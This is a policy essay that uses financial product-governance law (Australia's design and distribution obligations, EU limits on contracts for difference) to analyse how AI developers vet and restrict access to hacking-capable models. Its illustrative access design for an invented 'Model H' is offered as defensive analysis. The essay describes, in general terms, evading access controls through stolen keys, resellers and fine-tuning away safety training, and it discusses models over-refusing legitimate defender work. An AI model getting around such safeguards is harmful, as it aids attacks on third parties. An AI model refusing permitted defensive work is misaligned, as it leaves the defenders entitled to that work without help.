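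Nobody seems to know how many retail clients left for unregulated or non-EU providers. When ESMA asked for evidence on its measures, it received ten replies, eight of them from market participants or industry associations. Several reported that retail clients were trading more with such providers. Marek Wołos of the Chamber of Brokerage Houses said in Finance Magnates' *ESMA’s effects are being felt* that the people moving were the more active and experienced investors. The industry disliked the limits and had a reason to stress this effect. But the claim is plausible, since the clients who most want high leverage have the most reason to look for it elsewhere.

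A country that cannot control the foreign firms selling to its citizens can sometimes be helped by regulators in the firms' home country, who can restrain them from exporting a product. Union Standard, the Australian issuer that later received record penalties, also sold CFDs to customers in China. ASIC's *Federal Court finds CFD issuers engaged in systemic unconscionable conduct* (2024) reported that the firm knew, or ought to have known, that these customers were probably breaking Chinese law, and did not warn them. Justice Wigney held that the general duties of an Australian licence holder extend to customers abroad.

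Union Standard was also held responsible for EuropeFX and TradeFred, which operated under its licence. A licence can be valuable to people who could not get one themselves. *Sydney AFSL Firm Probed Over Alleged Links to Scammers* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ASIC was investigating a Sydney firm over alleged links to overseas operators accused of using its licence to target investors. Reported losses were A$138 million, but these are allegations.

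An AI developer that runs its own model can apply the same vetting to users in every country, so a user gains nothing by opening an account with a foreign affiliate unless the developer allows it. Evasion is easier through approved customers with foreign subsidiaries or contractors, and through cloud platforms that serve the model on the developer's behalf. A developer could copy the Australian rule and hold an approved organisation responsible for everything done with its access. It would also need to suspend that access quickly, because holding an organisation liable can take years. Union Standard had been insolvent for almost six years when the court set its penalty.

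### The exemption for personal advice

The duty to take reasonable steps does not apply to giving personal advice. Parliament exempted such advice because an adviser who studies one client's circumstances should be able to judge suitability better than an issuer that has only defined a class of customers. An adviser may sensibly recommend a product to someone outside its target market. The risk is that a sale can avoid the DDO's checks because of advice that is not really tailored to the client.

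*ASIC issues final warning to advice licensees over lead generators* (Martin, 2026) describes a warning that ASIC gave advice firms in November 2026 about lead generators, which are businesses that find potential clients and pass them on to advisers. ASIC had found unlicensed lead generators doing some of the advisers' work, including collecting facts about clients and assessing their appetite for risk. A business that depends on referrals for its income has no incentive to record an answer that would prevent one. If the adviser relies on those records, the client has had no better check than a CFD questionnaire would provide.

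Many people with money in Shield and First Guardian, two investment funds that collapsed, had moved retirement savings into them on an adviser's recommendation. The exemption can only partly explain these losses. Advisers have a separate legal duty to act in the client's best interests, which should have prevented unsuitable recommendations. Matching investors to suitable funds also cannot protect them if the people running a fund lose or misuse the money.

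A security vendor that uses a restricted AI model for clients the developer has not vetted is in a similar position to an adviser. A good vendor knows its client and has the client's permission to test the systems, but a careless one may accept an anonymous customer's word that it owns them. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting what vendors may pass on. Leaving the vetting to vendors would create the same gap as the advice exemption.

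### False answers, stolen keys and shared accounts

Customers can also get around a limit without the firm's help, most simply by giving false answers. A firm that accepts those answers too easily may still be liable. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal partially dismisses judicial review challenge to FOS decision* describes a British case in which a client who had given incorrect information in his account-opening documents became a professional client. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, found that the firm had not adequately assessed his expertise and had misclassified him. It first proposed that he bear 25 per cent of his losses because of the incorrect information, but later revised this.

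Splitting a loss between the firm and the client works when only they are affected. It does much less for the victim of a cyberattack, who had no part in the vetting. An AI developer therefore has more reason than a CFD firm to prevent the deception by checking applicants' evidence with outside sources.

Even perfect vetting establishes only who opened the account. In copy trading, a lawful example from finance, a client's account automatically repeats another trader's trades. In 2023–24, 26,243 retail CFD clients used such a service, and 67 per cent of them lost money, almost the same share as among retail clients generally. The issuer may have tested these clients' knowledge of CFDs, but somebody else was choosing the trades. ASIC has potential concerns about how well issuers supervise the traders being copied.

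People can evade limits on AI accounts by using access that the developer gave to someone else. An approved user might lend a login to a colleague, a thief might steal an API key, or a reseller might open many accounts and sell access to strangers. Identity checks at sign-up do little to prevent the first two, because a real, approved person opened the account. They do more against resellers, who need a new identity for every account.

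Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful. If a customer replaces a key every seven days and a thief steals it at a random moment, it works for another three and a half days on average. That is much better than a key that never expires, but a thief can do a lot of harm with a capable model in three days. Replacement also achieves little if the thief can still access the place where the customer stores its keys. OpenAI's hardware keys protect sign-ins better.

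Developers can look for signs of sharing in how people use an account. Use at all hours is a weaker sign of sharing for an AI account than for a human trader's, because an honest security team may leave agents running overnight. A sudden change in the kind of work or in the systems an account targets is probably a stronger sign.

Even a good detector will flag many innocent users. Suppose 50 of 10,000 approved accounts are in the wrong hands, and a detector catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag 40 bad accounts and about 100 good ones, so only 29 per cent of its flags will be correct. A developer that suspended every flagged account would cut off many defenders, possibly in the middle of an attack on their systems. It could instead ask flagged users to verify themselves again and have a person review the rest.

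Restricting a model to a short list of organisations makes unauthorised access less likely but does not rule it out. In April 2026 outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to only about 50 organisations. Any employee or contractor of an approved organisation might leak access. If every organisation has an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200, roughly the number in Project Glasswing after its June expansion. A developer that keeps admitting organisations should therefore expect leaks and plan how to detect and stop them.

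### Unlicensed brokers and relabelled products

A customer turned away by one firm can look for another that asks fewer questions. In finance, this may be an unlicensed broker abroad, often found through social media. The FCA found that influencers were promoting unregulated offshore firms without making this clear, and that some promised unrealistic returns to people who copied trades or paid for tips. At one firm, more than 90,000 people lost about £75 million in this way over four years, an average of roughly £830 each. The firm was outside the British rules, so a more careful questionnaire at a licensed broker would not have protected these customers and might even have led some of them to use the firm.

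Substitutes can also come from licensed firms. After the EU limited CFDs, some respondents told ESMA that clients were moving to other leveraged products, and several warned that firms were repackaging CFDs in a different legal form. Harneys' *ESMA reinforces investor protection in CFD compliance* (2026) reports that ESMA reminded firms of the CFD rules in February 2026 after more of them began to offer perpetual futures, which also give leveraged exposure to assets such as Bitcoin.

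*ASIC moves to bring crypto-settled CFDs under 2037 rules* (Australian Broker, 2026) describes ASIC's plan to extend its order to CFDs settled in digital assets, which would close a gap of this kind. Regulators can avoid some of these later fixes by defining a product by its effect on the client. The equivalent for AI is to define a restricted model by what it can do in tests, regardless of its name or price.

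The limits had benefits despite the substitutes. National regulators in the EU reported that CFD clients paid much lower costs and that firms had to close clients' positions less often. No authorised market in binary options remained for retail clients. These results cover only the clients who stayed with authorised firms, so they overstate the improvement for everyone who traded before the limits.

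### Open-weight models

The main substitute for a restricted AI model is an open-weight one. Someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI rejects can download a model and run it without an application, a hardware key or any record of what they asked. In finance, a client who turns to an unlicensed broker usually gets a worse deal and may never get their money back. An open model may also be less capable than the restricted one, but the lack of monitoring appeals to criminals.

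Safeguards built into an open model offer limited protection because anyone who holds the model's parameters can change them. Toh and Jain cite research in which a team removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than US$200 of computing. That was an older and weaker model, but the problem remains. Tests of the original model are also a poor guide to the modified versions that others publish. Customers can do something similar to a closed model if the developer lets them train their own versions of it, but the developer can detect the attempt and end it.

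The developer of an open model could also remove material about cyberattacks from the training data, so that the model lacks the knowledge instead of refusing to share it. The model might still keep much of its hacking ability, because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing software. Restoring the missing knowledge is probably harder than removing a refusal, since someone has to teach the model the material. But that material exists elsewhere, and a skilled attacker may already have it.

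The best open models are some months behind the strongest closed ones in general ability, though the gap in hacking may be larger or smaller. Its size largely determines what vetting achieves. Suppose that all malicious applicants would do equal harm with the restricted model. The share of that harm which vetting prevents is then

c × (1 − s × a)

where c is the share of malicious applicants the developer rejects, s is the share of those who switch to an open model, and a is the harm they can do with it as a fraction of what they could have done with the restricted one. If the developer rejects 90 per cent, 80 per cent of those switch, and the open model is 85 per cent as harmful, vetting prevents 29 per cent of the harm. If the open model is only half as harmful, vetting prevents 54 per cent. The developer's screening is equally good in both cases.

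Vetting is most useful soon after a developer creates a new capability, and becomes less useful as open models catch up. If those models are six months behind, a restriction that begins in April has lost most of its purpose by October, though the developer can still monitor its own users. The delay helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws, and giving them time to do so was part of Anthropic's reason for Project Glasswing. Long waits for access leave honest defenders less time to do this, and those who give up may turn to open models.

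Restricting open models would also have drawbacks, because these models let researchers check results independently, let organisations keep sensitive data on their own computers, and make people less dependent on a few companies. In 2024 a US government report found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks. Models have become far better at hacking since then, so the finding is a weak guide to today's most capable open models. Toh and Jain would allow open release of less capable models but forbid it for frontier models.

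### Where the issuer's duty stops

A duty on the issuer works best against evasion that the issuer carries out or profits from, and less well the further the evasion is from the issuer's own records and systems.

| Form of evasion | What a duty on the issuer or developer can do | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassifying clients or approving doubtful users | Most of the work, if someone outside the firm inspects its decisions | The regulator or an independent auditor |
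| Steering clients to an offshore affiliate | Ban redirects and promotion within the group | The regulator in the other country |
| Sales through advisers or security vendors | Limit what intermediaries may pass on, and require reports from them | The body that licenses advisers; the vendor itself |
| False answers | Require evidence from outside sources | Prosecutors, in serious cases |
| Stolen or shared accounts | Require secure sign-in, monitoring and fast suspension | The approved customer, who controls its own staff and keys |
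| Unlicensed brokers | Almost nothing | Regulators, social media platforms and payment companies |
| Open-weight models | Apply before release, to developers the law can reach | Websites that host models; other governments |

The EU's rules on contracts for difference (CFDs) also prohibited firms other than the provider from "knowingly and intentionally" taking part in activities meant to get around the limits, including by standing in for the provider. A similar rule for AI could cover resellers and platforms that knowingly supply unapproved users. However, it is difficult to prove what a firm knew and intended, and a reseller in a country that does not cooperate could ignore the rule.

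For open-weight models, a duty has to take effect before publication, because a review triggered afterwards cannot recall the copies. Toh and Jain suggest testing whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. A developer could run this test privately and withhold the weights if the safeguards fail. But a national law would bind only the developers within its reach, and people anywhere can download a model published in another country.

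## What compliance costs and who pays

A firm that screens and monitors its customers pays for this work even if every customer turns out to be suitable. It may recover some of the money through higher prices. People it wrongly turns away are also worse off. Official estimates mainly cover what firms spend.

### Official estimates

The Australian government published drafts of its bill for comment between December 2017 and August 2018. The *Explanatory Memorandum* to one draft estimated that the DDO would cost the financial industry A$232.1 million a year. This covered writing new policies, changing how firms review and distribute products, communicating with other firms, and updating computer systems. The estimate had fallen to A$94.7 million by the time the government introduced the bill in September 2018, according to the Parliament of Australia's digest.

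The second figure is 59 per cent lower than the first, so neither deserves much confidence. The bill as introduced left out consumer credit, which Parliament added later, so the final law probably costs more than the second estimate. Both figures are annual totals for the whole industry and do not show what a single firm pays.

These cost forecasts can still be compared with the harm that prompted the law. The Financial System Inquiry's A$4 billion in net losses over ten years comes to A$400 million a year. The DDO would have to prevent 24 per cent of such losses to cover a cost of A$94.7 million, and 58 per cent to cover A$232.1 million. The true threshold is probably lower, because the rules are also meant to prevent other harm, such as the sale of insurance that people can never claim on. The draft included a commitment to a review after five years, which could replace the forecasts with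 actual costs.

The same draft put the cost of ASIC's product intervention power at only A$7.7 million a year, assuming that bans would be infrequent. ASIC used this cheaper power to impose leverage limits on CFDs, the measure with the best evidence of reducing losses. But a restriction can also reduce customers' choice of products, a loss that is not a compliance cost.

British figures allow an estimate of the cost per firm. In January 2018 the FCA extended MiFID II's product governance provisions, as guidance, to certain fund managers outside the directive. *Extension of MiFID II product governance provisions to non-MiFID firms* (2018) gives the expected costs, based on surveys of firms. The averages in the table are the market totals divided by the number of firms.

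| | 187 manufacturers | 220 distributors |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost, all firms | £3.1 million | £5.2 million |
| One-off cost, average firm | About £17,000 | About £24,000 |
| One-off cost, range in survey | £11,000 to £70,000 | £13,000 to £52,000 |
| Yearly cost, all firms | £5.6 million | £4.4 million |
| Yearly cost, average firm | About £30,000 | £20,000 |
| Yearly cost, range in survey | £25,000 to £31,000 | £11,000 to £44,000 |

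Manufacturers expected to spend the most each year on managing their relationships with other firms, followed by costs such as product testing and compliance monitoring. A company that sells directly to its customers avoids much of the cost of managing those relationships. The totals exclude one firm with unusually high estimates. Including it would have quadrupled the manufacturers' yearly cost to £22.6 million.

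The other manufacturers gave similar yearly estimates, which suggests that the cost depends little on a firm's size. If so, it is proportionally highest for small firms. A cost of £30,000 a year is 0.3 per cent of a £10 million fund but 0.003 per cent of a £1 billion fund, so only investors in the smaller fund would notice it in their returns.

### Less visible costs

Firms can pass these costs on. In *DDO indirect impact to be 'significant'*, Goh (2020) reported that the law firm Hall and Wilcox had warned that ASIC's draft guidance would make products more expensive to create and distribute, and that consumers might end up paying.

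Firms can also stop selling to the public. The Financial Services Council, an Australian industry body, says uncertainty about "reasonable steps" is causing fund managers to withdraw from the retail market. It does not say how many have left, and its members would benefit from lighter rules. But a manager with few retail investors could reasonably decide that serving them is not worth the legal risk.

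The FSC expects retail clients without an adviser to bear the loss of choice, and says financial advice often costs more than A$5,000. At that price, someone investing A$20,000 would spend a quarter of it on advice, so people with modest savings have the fewest alternatives when a fund closes to the public.

The CFD sector has shrunk too, but the DDO may not be the reason. ASIC counted 50 licensed firms issuing CFDs in 2023–24, down from more than 60 in 2021. It had cancelled six of the licences, and the leverage limits had made the business less attractive. Clients may also benefit when a badly run issuer leaves.

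Some spending on compliance achieves very little. The "traffic-light" templates that ASIC criticised were presumably cheaper than writing a target market determination (TMD) from scratch. But an issuer that used one still had to publish the document, review it periodically and train staff to apply it, even though it gave clients little protection.

Compliance also takes regulators a lot of work. ASIC's review of 52 CFD issuers took about 14 months. At that pace, reviewing 500 firms would take about 11 years. Part of the effort went on separate rules that require issuers to report their transactions, and ASIC found more than 70 million erroneous reports. Issuers also reported 127 per cent more breaches and similar problems to ASIC than in the previous year, which is a sign of better compliance but gives ASIC more to read.

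### Attempts to simplify the rules

Industry has argued from the start that the DDO cover too many low-risk products. In 2018 the Customer Owned Banking Association saw "absolutely no policy case" for including basic deposits, because the scandals behind the law involved complex investments and poor advice. ANZ, a large bank, said some deposits suit so many people that no distribution condition would be meaningful. The FSC now makes a similar complaint about exchange-traded funds, which people buy and sell like shares.

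The government replied in 2018 that simple products, such as add-on insurance, had harmed people too, and that firms could scale their effort to the risk. Many consumer groups had supported the new duties when the Financial System Inquiry consulted on them. The government's draft cites their view that making firms accountable increases trust in the system. Opposition senators wanted the law to cover more products, including credit, and to give customers better remedies.

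ASIC's *Regulatory simplification progress report* (2026) lists the design and distribution obligations (DDO) among the areas of law that respondents most often suggested simplifying. ASIC passed the ideas to the Treasury, because only the government can make substantial changes to the law. Respondents also asked for more guidance on the DDO. Sectors with many small businesses tended to prefer prescriptive guidance, probably because small firms have to pay lawyers to interpret a broad duty. Several respondents warned that oversimplifying ASIC's own legal instruments could create gaps or shift the burden onto licensed firms.

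The FSC calls its requests "technical changes", but one of them would have prevented ASIC from bringing the same case against Firstmac. The FSC suggests that merely giving a retail client a product disclosure statement should not have counted as distribution, and all 831 of Firstmac's contraventions consisted of doing that.

The Australian Treasury is considering extending the DDO to lead generation, and consulted on this after the collapse of Shield and First Guardian. In *Treasury's post-Shield and First Guardian reforms* (2026), Mallesons advises superannuation trustees to consider how this would affect them. In *Better regulation for greater productivity*, O'Rourke (2026) set out ASIC's position in November that simpler rules can help businesses but should not weaken consumer protection.

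Britain has put more political pressure on its regulators. In December 2024 the prime minister asked the FCA and 16 other regulators for changes that would support growth. According to Travers Smith's *Regulatory Roadmap 2026*, the FCA's chief executive reported a year later that the FCA had delivered most of nearly 50 such measures. Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2025) notes that the FCA also published final rules simplifying its insurance requirements in December 2025. The *UK Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026) lists a planned consultation on how the consumer duty applies through distribution chains, where the FCA's survey found some of the largest yearly costs.

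The FCA still sees value in product governance. Professional Paraplanner's *FCA sets out how firms can improve design of financial products* (2026) reports that, three years into the consumer duty, the regulator has found improvements in how firms design, monitor and distribute products. The FCA warned that poor design increases complaints, which also cost firms money. Slaughter and May reported that the EU's Council and Parliament agreed on a Retail Investment Strategy in December 2025.

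### What vetting costs AI developers and their applicants

The Financial System Inquiry rejected individual tests at the point of sale partly because they are expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic still check applicants individually, because a customer's intentions matter more for AI than for finance. If 10,000 people or organisations apply in a year and each application takes two hours to review, the developer needs about 12 full-time reviewers. It also needs staff to investigate suspicious use, and some of them must understand hacking well enough to tell an authorised test from an attack.

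Developers can save money by not hearing appeals. Shortly after Daybreak's two tiers began, OpenAI told applicants in a help page that it allowed no retries or appeals. Support staff could not overrule a decision or give further reasons. Withholding reasons can improve security, because a detailed explanation would help a malicious applicant prepare a better application. But hearing appeals need not be very expensive. If reviewers wrongly reject 3 per cent of 10,000 honest applicants, and a second reviewer spends an hour on each of those 300 cases, the work takes one person about eight weeks. Appeals from malicious applicants would add to that.

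OpenAI's mistakes show why users who lose access need a way to regain it. The company withdrew some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and let those it emailed reapply under current criteria, with no guarantee of regaining access. A security researcher could therefore lose a tool in the middle of a project without having done anything wrong.

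Applicants also have to wait for approval. In October Anthropic aimed to answer within seven business days, and it has since shortened its target for Defense Access to two days. Customers who used Mythos through another company's cloud platform had to wait about five more business days after approval, for a total of about 12 under the October target. That is too long for a team responding to a break-in, though not for one planning next year's security tests.

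Other burdens continue after approval. OpenAI's individual users must buy a hardware key, and both companies limit individual access to people with paid plans. Anthropic's Google Cloud customers must set up data sharing separately for each project, model and location. For each service it offers clients, a security firm must make six security commitments and name a company officer who signs off.

Data retention is the hardest condition for some firms to meet. A penetration tester may have promised clients that no outside company will keep their code or a list of their unfixed flaws. If an AI developer retains this material, there is another copy that a thief might steal. Anthropic's plan to let eligible organisations store the data in their own cloud systems would reduce this problem, but a small firm would then have to run that storage securely.

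### Legitimate work that safeguards block

Security professionals without special access, or whose access is too narrow, are blocked from some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Anthropic says anyone can use its public models to review code, find flaws in their own source code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. But its safeguards may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that a flaw is exploitable.

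A hospital's security team that finds a strange program on its network needs to know what the program does, and a software company with 200 reported flaws needs to know which ones an attacker could use. These are ordinary tasks for defenders. If an AI model stops helping with them, defenders can do the work by hand, apply for access or use an open-weight model.

The size of the problem is harder to establish. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own test, but criminals could have sent many of the same requests, so the test does not show how much legitimate work the model blocked. Measuring that properly would mean taking a sample of real requests from verified security teams, having independent experts decide which were legitimate, and counting how many of those the public model refused. The developers already hold most of the necessary data.

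OpenAI warns Daybreak customers that, even after approval, its systems may block, slow or reroute a request that looks high-risk or is too ambiguous. A customer can therefore complete the vetting and still have to ask support why a defensive task failed.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier at Anthropic and, with a few exceptions, at OpenAI. This keeps the most permissive models away from people who have no employer supervising them. It also excludes some capable defenders, since people working alone find and report many software flaws. An independent researcher may have a long public record of responsible work, which is better evidence of intent than a business registration.

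Small firms can apply for more, but they face the same problem as small fund managers. If applying and setting up the required security controls takes 40 hours, that is one hour per user in a team of 40 and 20 hours per user in a team of two. Large organisations are also more likely to have background checks and managed devices already.

Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. The concern is reasonable, but a security firm cannot change its country's laws by submitting better documents. The US government helps decide who gets the highest tier of access, so a foreign power company's access depends partly on a government it cannot vote for or easily challenge. Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

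People outside these programmes can still benefit from them. If an approved company finds and reports a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the fix is safer. A small business can also hire an approved firm to test its systems, but it then pays that firm's prices, much as an investor shut out of a fund may have to pay an adviser.

### Choosing winners in the security industry

When an AI developer denies a security company access to a model, the company may lose business to a competitor that has it, whereas a client rejected by a CFD firm as unsuitable usually saves money. In June, Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity because access to models had joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of competitive advantage. Organisations had by then spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

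The concern grew when OpenAI allowed some partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, to build its models into security products and services, which ordinary Daybreak customers may not do. A start-up with a better product but no partnership would have to compete using a model that refuses more of its requests.

Anthropic says its programme is meant to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can", and that access depends on an organisation's work, identity and security controls. OpenAI argues that vetting is needed because applying the same restrictions to attackers and defenders hinders honest work. Both arguments justify a selection process, but they don't show that the companies select fairly.

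A developer can have good reasons to prefer large vendors. One vendor may protect thousands of organisations, and one large partner is easier to monitor than a thousand small ones. Large vendors also bring large contracts, so an outsider cannot infer the developer's motive from its list of partners. Approval rates by company size and country would be better evidence, especially for applicants with similar security controls. If small firms with strong controls waited much longer or were rejected more often, it would be hard for the developer to rebut the charge that it favours large vendors for their revenue.

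The advantage may also be temporary, because rejected companies can build on open-weight models once those match the restricted model's abilities. But security customers often sign multi-year contracts, so a vendor that had the best model for six months could keep the clients it won long after its lead ended.

### Costs that grow with users and with models

| Cost | What it mainly grows with | Who bears it first |
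|---|---|---|
| Checking identities and evidence | Number of applicants | Developer and applicants |
| Hardware keys and other account security | Number of approved users | Customers |
| Monitoring and investigating suspicious activity | Amount of use | Developer |
| Legitimate work blocked by default safeguards | Amount of honest security work | Defenders without enough access |
| Testing hacking ability and adjusting safeguards | Number of models | Developer |
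| Outside inspection | Number of developers, and how often they change their models and rules | Regulator or auditor |

Monitoring costs depend more on how much a model is used than on how many people use it, because one approved team may run hundreds of agents overnight. Outside inspection could cost less than in finance, since only a few developers offer restricted models, whereas ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, had to visit 52 issuers to cover one type of product.

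Testing a model costs about the same for 100 users as for 10,000. If testing and adjusting safeguards costs US$1 million, that is US$10,000 per user with 100 users and US$100 per user with 10,000. A small developer with a capable model may therefore find a separate tier for vetted users too expensive, and either block the capability for everyone or release it with weaker checks.

Developers spend more time on reviews when each user needs a separate approval for each model. With 10,000 users, five models and two hours per review, separate approvals take 100,000 hours, while approvals that cover all five models take 20,000. Anthropic's tiers mostly use one approval for multiple models, while OpenAI requires separate approval for some of its cyber models.

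The quicker method risks automatically giving a user who was approved for one model access to a much more dangerous one. A developer could instead repeat the review only when a new model is substantially better at hacking. If one of the five models met that condition, the work would take 40,000 hours, still less than half the time needed to review everyone each time.

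## A target market determination for a hacking-capable AI model

Writing a target market determination, the document the DDO require, is one way to find out which parts of the DDO would work for AI. The example below is for an invented model, Model H, that can find unknown software flaws and write working exploits for them. The developer runs Model H on its own computers and has not released the parameters. No law requires such a document for an AI model, and the figures are starting points that a real developer would have to test.

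### An illustrative determination for Model H

#### Target market and evidence

Model H has three levels of access, each for a different capability.

| | Repair access | Analysis access | Attack access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Find flaws in code the user supplies and write patches | Take malware apart; show on an isolated copy that a flaw is real | Write exploits and run them against live systems |
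| Users in the target market | Anyone with an account | People and organisations that defend computer systems | Organisations that test systems for their owners |
| Evidence about the user | Payment details and a working phone number | Government ID, plus an employer's confirmation or a public record of reporting flaws | Business registration, the names of those who control the organisation, and two clients whom the developer contacts itself |
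| Evidence for each job | None | None | Proof that the system's owner agrees |

The target market excludes the following at every level:

- anyone who will not disclose who controls the account or organisation;
- anyone on a government sanctions list;
- anyone whom the developer has already removed for misuse;
- work on a live system without its owner's permission;
- ransomware and other tools for extortion.

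#### Distribution conditions for resellers

1. A cloud platform may offer Analysis and Attack access only to users whom the developer has approved. It must send the developer activity records linked to each user.
2. A security vendor may give its clients patches and reports, but not exploits or direct control of the model.
3. The developer and the reseller agree in writing who checks what. The company that deals directly with the user is responsible for the result.
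4. A reseller cuts off a user within one hour of the developer's instruction.

#### Monitoring

The developer keeps activity records for 60 days. Automated checks flag suspicious use, and a person reviews every flag on an Attack account within four hours. Each month an outside auditor reviews 30 randomly chosen approvals for Attack access and 30 refusals.

#### Review triggers

The developer reviews the determination every three months, and sooner if one of these events occurs.

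| Event | Immediate step | Deadline for the review |
|---|---|---|
| The developer confirms that an approved user attacked someone with Model H | Suspend the user; admit nobody new at that level | 5 business days |
| The auditor finds two or more defective approvals among the month's 30 | Admit nobody new to Attack access | 10 business days |
| Testers with Repair access obtain working exploits in more than 1 per cent of attempts | Block the capability that day | 5 business days |
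| Model H acts on a system its user did not specify | Stop unattended work at that level | 5 business days |
| The auditor finds that five or more of the month's 30 refused applicants had met the criteria | None | 20 business days |
| An open-weight model matches Model H in exploit tests | None | 20 business days, to consider wider access |

#### Reports to the regulator

The developer reports any confirmed attack to the regulator within 24 hours. Every three months, it reports applications, refusals, removals and the auditor's results for each level. It also gives the regulator a confidential annex with the settings of the automated checks.

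### Reasons for these entries

Attack access depends partly on the system owner's permission because the owner can confirm it, while nobody can check a customer's intentions directly. For instance, the developer could give the customer a code and let Model H start work only once the owner has published it on the system. A criminal could not then use Model H to attack a hospital's system directly. But they could build an exploit on their own copy of the hospital's software and use it on the hospital later, so the developer still has to check who the customer is.

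The reseller conditions follow EU financial rules. The European Commission requires firms that create a product together to record their responsibilities in a written agreement, and it gives ultimate responsibility to the firm with the direct client relationship. The 60-day period has a precedent in AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that companies can apply while people use their models, describes a 60-day abuse-monitoring tier on Google's cloud platform for designated models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

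A TMD is public, so including the alarm settings in it would help attackers avoid detection. Banks have the same problem with money laundering. American banks must report every currency transaction above US$10,000, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) notes that launderers respond by splitting large sums into smaller ones. The developer should therefore publish who may have access but tell only the regulator what sets off an alarm.

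The threshold of two defective approvals allows for chance. If 1 per cent of all approvals are defective, a sample of 30 will contain two or more in about 4 per cent of months. If 10 per cent are defective, it will do so in 82 per cent of months.

Most of the triggers use the developer's own records because outside reports often don't name the model. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, 177 of them in 2026 up to 17 November. Only 119 of the 289 entries name a model. A developer that waited for outsiders to link its model to an attack could miss many attacks, even reported ones.

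### Screening 10,050 applicants

Suppose 10,000 honest defenders and 50 hostile users apply for access. If a check stops 90 per cent of the hostile applicants and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the honest ones, the developer admits 5 attackers and turns away 500 defenders. The number of hostile applicants is a guess, but the total is plausible because OpenAI planned to expand an earlier version of its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026).

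The developer refuses 545 applicants, of whom only 45 (8 per cent) are hostile. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) discusses the same problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, in traveller screening, and criticises the EU's highest court for not addressing it in a ruling on passenger records.

With N honest and H hostile applicants, a check that stops a share d of the hostile and refuses a share f of the honest has these results:

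attackers admitted = H × (1 − d)

defenders turned away = N × f

| Hostile applicants stopped | Honest applicants refused | Attackers admitted | Defenders turned away | Defenders turned away per attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 | 500 | 11 |
| 90 per cent | 1 per cent | 5 | 100 | 2 |
| 99 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.5 | 500 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.5 | 2,000 | 40 |
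| 78.6 per cent | 5 per cent | 11 | 500 | 13 |

The bottom row uses real detection rates from a different task. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) tested a filter for harmful content. With flags limited to 5 per cent of safe requests, the filter caught 78.6 per cent of harmful ones, compared with 66.1 per cent for the next best model. Vetting applicants may be easier, because a reviewer can phone a referee, or harder, because an attacker has weeks to prepare an application. The filter also caught 93.2 per cent of harmful responses, which is a good reason to check what the model produces as well as who is asking.

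The results also depend on how many attackers apply. If 500 apply, the check in the top row admits 50 of them. If only 5 apply, it admits 0.5 on average and turns away 111 defenders for each attacker it stops. The developer cannot easily tell how many attackers apply, because an admitted attacker looks like any other approved user until something goes wrong.

Keeping out every attacker is much harder than keeping out most of them. If 50 hostile applicants apply and the check's errors are independent, a check that stops 90 per cent of hostile applicants has a 0.5 per cent chance of stopping all 50 (0.9⁵⁰). A check that stops 99 per cent has a 61 per cent chance. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 50, the check would have to stop 99.8 per cent of hostile applicants.

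The reach test requires only that customers are "likely" to be in the target market, which is a serious problem here. Of the 10,050 applicants, 99.5 per cent are honest. If every honest applicant is in the target market, a developer that admitted everybody without checking would pass. The test works for CFDs because unsuitable customers are common. A version for Model H would have to limit the expected harm from the people the developer admits.

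### What one mistake costs

The average losing CFD client lost about A$3,400 in 2023–24, and clients cannot lose more than the money in their accounts. Misclassified Binance clients lost more, with Justice Moshinsky recording an average of about A$24,000 each in trading losses and fees, but they all got the money back.

A hacker's victims may have no such limit on their losses. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes one person who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies over a couple of weeks while a security researcher watched. Researchers put the cost of the campaign at about US$5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). If we assume each break-in cost its victim A$100,000, 100 of them would cost A$10 million, which is about the combined yearly losses of 2,900 average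 loss-making CFD clients.

How strict the check should be depends on L, the harm prevented by stopping one attacker, and B, the benefit of admitting one more defender. The check that stops 90 per cent of attackers (45) and refuses 5 per cent of defenders (500) is better than no check if 45 × L is more than 500 × B, so L must be more than about 11 times B. The check that stops 99 per cent of attackers and refuses 20 per cent of defenders stops another 4.5 attackers but refuses another 1,500 defenders, so it is better than the first check only if L is more than about 333 times B.

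A second review of refused applicants involves a similar trade-off. Suppose it admits 90 per cent of the refused defenders and 10 per cent of the refused attackers. The number of defenders turned away then falls from 500 to 50, but the number of attackers admitted rises from 5 to 9.5. The second review is worthwhile only if L is less than 100 times B.

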